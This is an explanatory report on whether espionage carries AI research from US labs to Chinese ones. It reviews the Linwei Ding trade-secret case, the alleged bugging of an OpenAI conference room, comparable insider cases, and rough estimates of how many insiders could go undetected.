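# Espionage, open publication and the spread of AI research from US to Chinese labs

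## What is being claimed, and what is there to steal?

Knowledge of how to build AI moves from US companies to Chinese ones by several routes, some lawful and some criminal. The best-known US developers of large AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their most capable systems but keep the systems themselves and many of the methods behind them private. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their models for anyone to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the level of the frontier models, the most capable in existence, by the time Axios published *AI's manifesto war* (2026) in August. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), put the usual lag between private and downloadable models at about four months.

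Some investors, officials and lawmakers attribute part of that closeness to espionage. They say foreign spies work at US AI companies and pass unpublished research to Chinese labs. Testing this claim requires some idea of what goes into a model.

### How a company makes and releases a model

A language model is a very large mathematical formula whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first collect text, computer code and other material, discard the bad parts and decide how much of each kind to use. Those choices make up the data recipe. In pretraining, software feeds the model passages of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word-piece with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Their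 processing power, called compute, is the largest single expense.

The next stage is post-training, in which the company trains the model further on examples of good answers. It also has the model attempt tasks that software can score, and reinforces whatever led to high scores. Before and during training, researchers run many smaller experiments to find which methods are worth using at full scale. Most ideas fail, and a list of the failures also has value because a competitor who has it can skip them.

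Training produces a file of weights. A company with a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send in questions and receive outputs. A company with an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with enough chips can run or modify it. Publishing the weights reveals much less than the whole method. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that a strict definition of open source requires, though a public consortium in Switzerland has released weights, data and training code together.

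### Who says that the labs are penetrated

The most quoted version of the claim comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In March 2024 he was arguing on X with Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, about whether companies should publish their AI research. As Confino recounted in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (2024), Khosla asked whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project", the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

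Andreessen took the comparison further, writing that if AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, then OpenAI ought to have strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. He saw instead "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". A spy, he wrote, could bribe the cleaners to stick USB devices into laptops. His "own assumption" was that every American lab of this kind was already "fully penetrated", with China downloading all the labs' research and code every night.

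From this he concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, which he did not want. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, reported his clarification that he was mocking closed development and the people who defend it. Andreessen's own follow-up began "Of course every part of this is absurd", but it is unclear how much he was taking back. In its first three points he rejected the nuclear comparison, defended everyone's freedom to work on AI and opposed nationalisation. He did not withdraw the guess about penetration in any of them, so he may well have believed it. But he had labelled it a guess, and he described a way in without offering any sign that somebody had used it. Elon Musk, who had just sued OpenAI, replied that theft by a state "would certainly be easy", and Khosla agreed that the top firms needed better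 security. People who agreed on little else therefore agreed that defences were weak, but none of these statements is testimony about a breach.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, soon reproduced the passage without the follow-up that qualified it. He used it in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, to support government-grade secrecy, roughly the policy Andreessen had been ridiculing.

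Andreessen's firm returned to the subject on 13 April 2026 with a podcast episode featuring its other founder, Ben Horowitz. In the blurb for a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), the firm wrote that secrecy "was always a delusion", given how many Chinese nationals work at Google and OpenAI. The blurb is promotional and doesn't quote Horowitz. According to Columbia Business School's account of the talk behind the episode, he argued that even the Manhattan Project could not keep spies out, that information now spreads instantly, and that clamping down on research would only slow the United States. His argument in that account does not mention nationality. In February 2026, he told The Innermost Loop in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* that the Soviet Union had obtained the bomb's trigger mechanism "part for part" despite classification. In October 2025, he had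 told Fortune (2025) that many Chinese nationals in the United States "are helping our companies".

The blurb's only evidence is that employees come from China, and it doesn't say how many. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many of them work for the Chinese government, and Andreessen's bribed cleaners need not be Chinese. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, describes how the Chinese Communist Party puts pressure on people through family and financial ties. That is a reason to protect staff from coercion, but it isn't evidence that any particular person gave in. Horowitz's historical argument is stronger, though it proves less than he wants. The Soviet Union did get the bomb, but that doesn't show how long secrecy delayed it, and the dispute over AI models is about delays of months.

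Both men have an interest in the answer. If secrets leak anyway, keeping models closed gains nothing, and publishing them is much easier to defend. Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years, as Masnick notes, and Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models when he wrote his post. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sets out its policy case in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. It also invested in OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and in the coding tool Cursor. The Information reported in *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* that the sales of the two were worth over $8 billion to the firm. Johnston (2026), a critic of the firm, writes in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that it helped launch a $100 million political fund. Horowitz was still arguing against limits on open models in July 2026, in the episode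 *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). These interests don't make the claim false, and Aschenbrenner, who wanted the opposite policy, believed much the same thing about the labs.

A more recent version of the claim comes from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS News in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). In October 2026 he said he was 90 percent confident that both companies have Chinese spies, as the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in Malayalam under the headline *There Are Chinese Spies at OpenAI and Anthropic!* (2026). He left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he does not gain if his warnings raise its value, as Pearl (2026) noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. His time at both companies gives some weight to his opinion on how easy spying would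 be, but the 90 percent figure measures only how sure he is.

The companies themselves describe attempts. In a filing before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies have good reason to list many risks in such filings, because investors can sue over the ones left out, but Anthropic described this as something that had already happened as well as a future risk.

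### Five claims in one

In its weakest form the claim is that some foreign government has at some time had a helper inside some US AI company. Few people who follow espionage would bet against that, and almost nothing follows from it about Chinese models. The strongest form has every leading lab penetrated, its research and code flowing to China more or less continuously, and Chinese open-weight models staying close to the frontier because of it. To get from the weak form to the strong one, five things have to be true:

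1. An agent is on staff. The word covers a trained intelligence officer under a false name, and equally an ordinary employee who takes money or gives in to threats.
2. The agent reaches valuable research. A company can employ a spy who never gets near the methods behind its next model.
3. The research gets to a Chinese lab. A spy normally reports to an intelligence service, and the service must then pass the material to engineers, perhaps at a private company, who recognise what it is.
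4. The lab can use it, which takes chips, data and people with enough experience to make an unfamiliar method work.
5. An open-weight model improves sooner as a result, meaning sooner than the lab's own research and everything already public would have allowed.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Court records and company investigations can show who was on staff and which files they opened. It is much harder for outsiders to see what happens inside a Chinese lab, though anyone can test the finished open-weight models. Good evidence for one claim does little to support the others, because a spy may send home material that nobody reads, and a model may improve quickly through published papers alone.

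Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. So every link can be likely even though the whole chain probably fails for any single agent. The chance that at least one agent succeeds rises with the number of undetected insiders.

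Even where the threat of espionage is real, it may come from a country other than China. Aschenbrenner lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the states that might steal AI secrets, and Constantin mentions a Russian whom US prosecutors have charged with stalking staff of the data company Palantir.

### What can be taken

"AI research" covers very different objects, and they differ most in how easily a person can carry them out of the building.

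| Asset | What it consists of | How portable it is | What the taker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers of a finished model | Terabytes for a large model | Enough chips to run it |
| Code | Software for training, testing and running models | Usually fits on a memory stick | Similar hardware, or engineers to adapt the code |
| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better | From one sentence to a few pages | Compute to test the method and skill to make it work |
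| Data recipes | Sources, filters and proportions of the training material | A few pages, though the data is vast | Comparable data |
| Data-centre and chip designs | Drawings, specifications and control software | Many files | Factories, suppliers and years of building |
| Plans | Research priorities, budgets and release dates | A conversation | Very little, but plans go stale quickly |

A model's weights take up far more storage than a description of the methods used to make it. One trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which would fill thirty-two 64-gigabyte memory sticks or fit on one large portable drive. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, and security software can look for a transfer of that size.

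A method, by contrast, can be simple enough to memorize. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla result, which says roughly that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train on about twenty word-pieces of text for every weight in the model. Earlier models had used far less text for their size. If DeepMind had kept the result secret, any employee who knew it could have taken it elsewhere without a scanner detecting anything.

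Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that protecting methods was more urgent in 2024 than protecting weights, because the methods for later models were already taking shape in the labs. The weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. He estimated that methods improve at a baseline rate of half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result needs about a third as much compute each year. At that rate, his estimate that stolen secrets could be equivalent to ten times as much compute assumes methods two years ahead of the thief's own, and a hundredfold gain would require a four-year lead. A four-month lead would be equivalent to about 1.5 times as much compute, so the value of stealing a secret depends heavily on how long it would otherwise have stayed secret.

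He also estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens needed the implementation details of any given breakthrough. Traders had told him that an hour's conversation could give away a trading firm's whole advantage, and he thought many AI secrets were just as easy to pass on. This seems right for the idea behind a breakthrough, but less obviously so for the many small adjustments that make it work at full scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research questions. A likely reason, judging from the table, is that securing a server protects the files on it but not what people remember.

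### The routes out, and the two crimes

AI knowledge travels by six routes. One is insiders, who misuse authorised access to take or pass on a company's secrets. Another is hacking, which often begins with deceiving a person. In one campaign, according to the security firm Proofpoint, a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Those logins would be more useful for learning about plans than for obtaining training code.

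Researchers also change jobs and take their experience with them, and companies and universities publish papers. Developers release open-weight models, which rivals can study and build on. If a model is closed, a competitor can still collect its outputs and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of using distillation against US models. Distillation needs no spy, and it can pass on a model's abilities without revealing how the first company produced them.

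The routes overlap in practice. An engineer who resigns and joins a Chinese company has only changed jobs, but one who also copies confidential design files on the way out may have committed a crime. Two US offenses are relevant here. Trade secret theft means taking valuable confidential business information for someone else's economic benefit. Economic espionage is trade secret theft that the person intends, or knows, will benefit a foreign government or its agent. The files and the method of copying can be the same in both, but prosecutors must also prove the link to a state for economic espionage. An employee who steals designs purely to start a private company in Shanghai has therefore committed trade secret theft, and may have committed economic espionage as well if they expect the Chinese government to benefit. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes.

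Neither definition matches what people usually mean by spying. An employee who reports to a foreign service on colleagues' habits, but takes no trade secret, commits neither offence, though other laws may apply. Reading a rival's published paper is not theft. Prosecutors bring a charge when they believe they can prove it. A conviction means they did, but economic espionage depends on what the thief intended or knew, so a jury can convict without any evidence that a Chinese lab received the files, let alone trained a better model with them.

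## Have foreign agents been found on the staff of US AI companies?

US courts have convicted some technology workers of stealing AI-related trade secrets and others of secretly serving foreign governments. The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding came closest to involving both. A jury convicted him of economic espionage, but in August 2026 the judge threw out all of those counts.

### How Ding took the files

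Ding joined Google in May 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train and run models such as Gemini. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that shares out the work. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives prosecutors' account of what he did with that access.

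From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded material to a personal Google account. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trial concerned only 105 of them, which came to 2,425 pages according to The Wire China, a business magazine. These are the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

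Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that when Ding copied and pasted material into the Notes application, he removed the author names and folder locations that the company's software used to recognise sensitive documents. Google was tracking about six million uploads and downloads a day. It also had a system that could raise an alarm when an employee's badge and login were used in different places. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he had an intern scan his badge at the office. His laptop's internet address placed him in China on the same days, but nobody at Google noticed the mismatch.

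Google did notice a smaller upload of 66 files that month. Some of them contained information about employees, so the company suspected that Ding was planning to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and the investigator closed the case.

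Ding resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Someone outside Google then told the company that he had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Google cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the uploads that had begun nineteen months before. The company had already questioned him, but it discovered the main theft only after this tip. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

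### What the files contained

Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, all concerning hardware or the software that runs it. Two covered the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip Google designs for itself. One was for the chip's internal specifications, and the other was for the design and performance of the machines and systems built around it. A third category covered the software that divides work among TPUs. Google also buys AI chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company, and two categories covered the custom machines that hold them and the software that lets them communicate. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed to move data quickly between machines, and its software.

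Ding's files were about supplying compute, not how to train a model. The seven categories included no model weights, data recipes or algorithmic secrets. The files still matter, because a lab that connects its chips well can train a larger model for the same money. The TPU documents would be most useful to someone who could design a similar chip and have it manufactured. The GPU documents were closer to immediate use. A business plan Ding discussed in February 2023 involved buying Nvidia GPUs and linking them into a machine large enough to train a language model.

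The value of the documents was a central dispute at the trial. Prosecutors told the jury that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The two sides could both be right, because a document can save an experienced team months of design work without being enough to build the system. The law required the jury to decide only whether the information was secret, properly protected and valuable because it was secret.

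### Ding's Chinese ventures

Ding had been looking for work in China since well before the first upload. He began talking to a recruiter there in August 2020, and from 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six companies. Messages shown at the trial and reported by The Wire China include some of these companies' doubts about how well Google experience transfers. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research. Another company worried that Google builds so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might struggle elsewhere.

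In the spring of 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company working on data privacy. Ding took the call in May and began the uploads the same month. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He accepted without telling Google. While he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, he and Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, decided to raise money for a platform that would join large numbers of AI chips into one supercomputer. They pitched it to several well-known investors, but none invested. Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese fund, wanted more detail on the implementation. Prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents whenever investors asked for more technical detail.

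He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that gives start-ups money and advice in exchange for a stake. In November he signed seven percent of Zhisuan over to MiraclePlus and presented the company to investors. In his slides, he described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips. According to the indictment, Zhisuan explained its business plan in a company document: "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

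Ding invented some of what he told people in China. Prosecutors showed the jury an email account that they said he had created to impersonate a Google vice-president and give himself a reference. A MiraclePlus biography credited him with a platform that Anthropic and OpenAI were using. His boasts to investors are good evidence of how he wanted to profit from Google's name, but they do little to show that he could have built what he promised.

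His connections to the Chinese state came late. In November 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, which offered to invest if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. He visited a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and he listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank among Zhisuan's prospective customers. Around early December he applied to a Shanghai talent programme. Chinese authorities use such programmes to offer money and other incentives to people who bring expertise from abroad. He wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard.

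### The verdict and the ruling that undid half of it

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they increased the theft counts to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven matching counts of economic espionage. He pleaded not guilty to all of them.

His lawyers admitted the copying. They told the jury that he had made notes to remember his own work, and that planning a company while still employed at a large one is common in Silicon Valley. They also disputed that the papers were secret. According to Bloomberg Government's report on the trial's opening, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), some of the technology was already public in Google's patents, and one of the items marked confidential was a cartoon. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could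 open many of the documents, whereas the indictment had described access as limited to staff whose jobs required it.

On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury therefore accepted that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. But if the figure of 160,000 is even roughly right, a spy would not have needed any particular job at Google to get these papers, which is still awkward for the company.

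The Justice Department called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the conviction lasted less than seven months. Economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government to have ordered the theft or helped with it. Ding argued before the trial that it did, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only what Ding himself had intended or known.

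The prosecutors had charged thefts that ended in April 2023, but most of their evidence about state bodies came from the following autumn and winter. At a hearing in June 2026, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's state of mind in the spring from what he did months later. The prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find he had the plan from the start. They also pointed to his download of the same files from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023, when he was certainly courting state bodies. Chhabria answered that Ding had already stolen those files, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

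Later that month the judge refused Ding a new trial, writing that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", in an order reproduced in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but left the seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

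The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggest, because it depended on what Ding intended while he was taking the files. There is fairly strong evidence that by the end of 2023 he hoped to work with the Chinese state. But a man who steals for his own start-up and later looks for state customers is a different kind of problem from an agent placed or recruited by a government. Nothing at the trial pointed to a handler, a payment from an intelligence service or a threat.

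On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum was ten years in prison on each count. Judges can be much harsher when the secrets are military. Another Californian engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count of stealing missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice. The department is appealing against Ding's espionage acquittals, and Ding is appealing against his theft convictions.

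### Did a Chinese lab use the files?

There is no public evidence that a Chinese lab obtained the documents Ding took. Prosecutors showed the jury no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them to his personal account. His company, Zhisuan, was hardly a lab. Ding registered it in October 2023, less than three months before the FBI seized his devices, and it had two full-time employees and one part-timer.

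The closest thing to a transfer in the record is a video that Ding uploaded from his work computer in August 2023, after MiraclePlus asked applicants for a product demonstration. He made it viewable to anyone with the link, and a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later, according to Google's logs. According to prosecutors, the video showed Google's product, which Ding presented as his own. If so, a Chinese investor saw some Google technology, though a sales video would help an engineer much less than design documents.

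It is harder to rule out that Ding shared information in person. In August 2022 Yuan asked him on WeChat to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, he replied that documents were covered "but knowledge is not" once a person leaves the job. Ding still worked at Google at the time. He then spent five months in China while working for both companies, and a conversation there would not have appeared in Google's logs.

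The US government has since gone further than the court. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The department concluded, without a trial, that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft. An owner who steals files for his company arguably meets that test even if nobody there reads them. China's commerce ministry, which had an obvious interest in denying the charge, objected and said that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

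### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent case involves OpenAI, a leading model developer, and Saudi Arabia rather than China. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

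Security footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, near the room on several dates before the discovery. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. These details are allegations from the criminal complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he previously worked at Meta. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty.

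If prosecutors are right, someone planted the device where it could record valuable information. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with the government. Systems that watch for unusual downloads also wouldn't detect a recorder in a television. In October, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

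Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, an offence that does not require any foreign involvement. They have not charged him with trade secret theft, economic espionage or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. In discussing the arrest, however, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, mentioned "foreign threats", and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

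The alleged Saudi connection has come up mainly in the argument over bail. In October a San Francisco judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held because there was a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Tse allowed his release with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

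In the request that led to Alfozan's release, the defence wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, or for the "speculation" that he was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Neither statement is conclusive. "No new evidence" after six weeks is some reason to doubt the espionage theory, since investigators had his contacts and presumably his devices, but the wording is the defence's. Somebody who bugs a boardroom may be working for a government, but he could also want gossip about his employer or information to trade on, and the present charge would fit any of these motives.

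### Employees of other technology companies

Courts have found foreign agents on the staff of American technology companies outside AI. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Middle East media partnerships for Twitter, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted a luxury watch and payments from a Saudi official, and the Saudis wanted information about users who criticised their government. A colleague whom prosecutors accused of looking up thousands of accounts had already left for Saudi Arabia. The *Appendix* (2025) to Abouammo's petition to the US Supreme Court shows that an appeals court ruled on his case in December 2024 and refused to rehear it in March 2025.

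China has also had agents of this kind. Ping Li, who worked for the telecoms company Verizon and later for another technology company, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to act as an agent of the Chinese government. He had supplied its Ministry of State Security with information over several years, much of it about Chinese dissidents and some about his employers. He was sentenced to four years in prison. His work had nothing to do with AI models, but he fits the usual idea of a spy on a company's staff better than Ding does.

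There have been more thefts in the self-driving car industry. Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's car project, copied confidential files shortly before he was due to join XPeng, a Chinese car maker. The FBI arrested him at an airport in 2018, and he later pleaded guilty and received 120 days in prison. Prosecutors charged two more Apple engineers, in 2019 and 2023, with taking material from the same project. Anthony Levandowski, the most famous defendant in the field, took internal documents from Google's self-driving unit to an American rival, Uber, where he led similar work. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and received 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

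Chip companies have the same problem, and China isn't always the country involved. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Another case involved Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Engineers left its Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and took confidential files with them. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $60 million, and admitted that one of the engineers had used Micron's information in UMC's design work. Jinhua went to trial, and in 2024 a judge acquitted it of economic espionage.

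| Employer and defendant | What was taken | Alleged beneficiary | Legal outcome | Evidence that the receiver used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Linwei Ding | 105 documents on AI chips and data-centre software | His start-up, Zhisuan; prosecutors also alleged the Chinese state | Seven theft convictions; acquittal on seven espionage counts; both sides appealing | None |
| OpenAI: Abdulrahman Alfozan | Possibly recordings of executive meetings | None charged; prosecutors cite Saudi ties | One interception charge; not-guilty plea; release on bond | None |
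| Twitter: Ahmad Abouammo | Information about users | Saudi government | Conviction as an unregistered agent | No AI research involved |
| Verizon and another company: Ping Li | Information about dissidents and employers | Chinese government | Guilty plea; four years | No AI research involved |
| Apple: Xiaolang Zhang | Files on self-driving hardware | XPeng, a Chinese car maker | Guilty plea; 120 days | None known |
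| Google's self-driving unit: Anthony Levandowski | Internal project documents | Uber, a US company | Guilty plea; 18 months; pardon | Not part of his guilty plea |
| Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary: several engineers | Memory-chip designs and processes | UMC and Fujian Jinhua | UMC's guilty plea; Jinhua's acquittal | Yes, UMC admitted some use |

### Which links in the chain do the cases prove?

Ding's convictions bear on the first two of the five claims that make up the espionage story. They prove that one insider reached valuable technical material and took it out of the company, keeping it in his personal account for more than a year. They don't prove that he was anybody's agent, and the material belonged to the part of AI development furthest from the methods that supposedly explain China's models. Nobody has proved that it reached a Chinese lab, or any of the later claims.

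Alfozan's case proves none of these things yet. A conviction on the present charge would establish that an OpenAI employee tried to listen in on the company's leaders. Prosecutors would still need evidence of who the recordings were for. If they were for someone in Riyadh, the case would tell us little about Chinese labs.

The convictions of Abouammo and Li prove that foreign governments recruit people inside American technology companies, and Li's shows that China is one of them. The same governments are very likely interested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so these cases make an agent at an AI company considerably more plausible. They are weak evidence of how often such an agent obtains research. The Micron case, from another industry, shows what can happen after a theft. A competitor in Asia received the stolen designs and was able to use some of them. Lawyers could establish this because UMC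 was a defendant with a reason to make a deal, and no Chinese AI developer has been in that position in any of these cases. None of the prosecutions has produced evidence about how a Chinese model was trained.

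## How many undetected insiders could there be?

An insider appears in conviction figures only if a colleague or software detects something, the employer tells the authorities, prosecutors have evidence they can show in public, and a jury convicts. Courts have convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets from Google, but they have not yet convicted anyone of working for a foreign government inside a company that builds frontier models. The true number of such agents could be zero or much higher.

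Lists of past cases can also overcount spies. In *China’s spy network in the Golden State*, Winton and Jarvie (2026) include "software engineer at Google" among the jobs that Chinese spies have held in California, and link to the announcement of Ding's conviction. They wrote this in November, nearly three months after the judge acquitted Ding of espionage.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose five of a company's employees are agents, and the company has a 10 percent chance of catching each one in a given year. If those chances are independent, the company has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of catching none of them in one year and a 21 percent chance (0.9^15) of catching none in three years.

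The 5,000 employees play no part in the sum. They only show how rare the agents are, at one in a thousand. The answer depends on how many agents there are and how often the company catches them, and it moves a lot with both. These are the chances of catching nobody in three years:

| Agents on staff | Company catches 2% a year | Company catches 10% a year | Company catches 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
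| 1 | 94% | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 74% | 21% | 1% |
| 20 | 30% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 50 | 5% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for an AI lab, so we can't tell which row or column of the table applies. Some combinations are still unlikely. At a yearly catch rate of 10 percent, ten agents would have only a 4 percent chance of all going uncaught for three years. Someone who thinks that 500 of the 5,000 employees are agents, and that the company has caught none of them in three years, must also think that the yearly catch rate is below about 0.2 percent or that the agents have been very lucky. That could be true, but it needs an argument. The explanation that agents go uncaught because they are so good fits five agents as well as five hundred, so it isn't evidence for either number.

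A clean record also makes it somewhat more likely that there are no agents at all. If we start by assuming that there are either zero or five agents, with equal probability, three clean years should lower the probability of five from 50 percent to 17 percent if the catch rate is 10 percent. If the catch rate is 2 percent, the probability should fall only to 42 percent, because the company would probably have missed five agents anyway.

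Assuming that each agent's detection is independent understates the chance that all of them go undetected. If there is an even chance that the company's monitoring software cannot recognise the agents' method at all, and it otherwise catches each agent at a rate of 20 percent a year, the average catch rate is still 10 percent. But the chance of catching none of five agents in three years rises from 21 to 52 percent, because a blind spot in the software protects every agent who uses it. Google's software had such a blind spot when Ding pasted documents into the Notes application.

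### Caught but not convicted

The example is about what the company knows, but the public usually hears of an agent only if prosecutors bring charges. If a company catches 10 percent of its agents a year and one case in five becomes public, outsiders hear about 2 percent of the agents each year. With five agents on staff, there would be a 74 percent chance that outsiders hear of none over three years.

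There is some reason to think that cases stay hidden. In *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026), former FBI officials say that technology companies and US officials have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage cases for fear of hurting the companies' business. In one example from the late 1980s, FBI agents in San Francisco identified a suspected Chinese operative at a firm doing classified research, followed him, tapped his phone and asked the firm's chief executive for help. The case had never been reported before the article, so anyone counting public cases would have missed it for more than 35 years.

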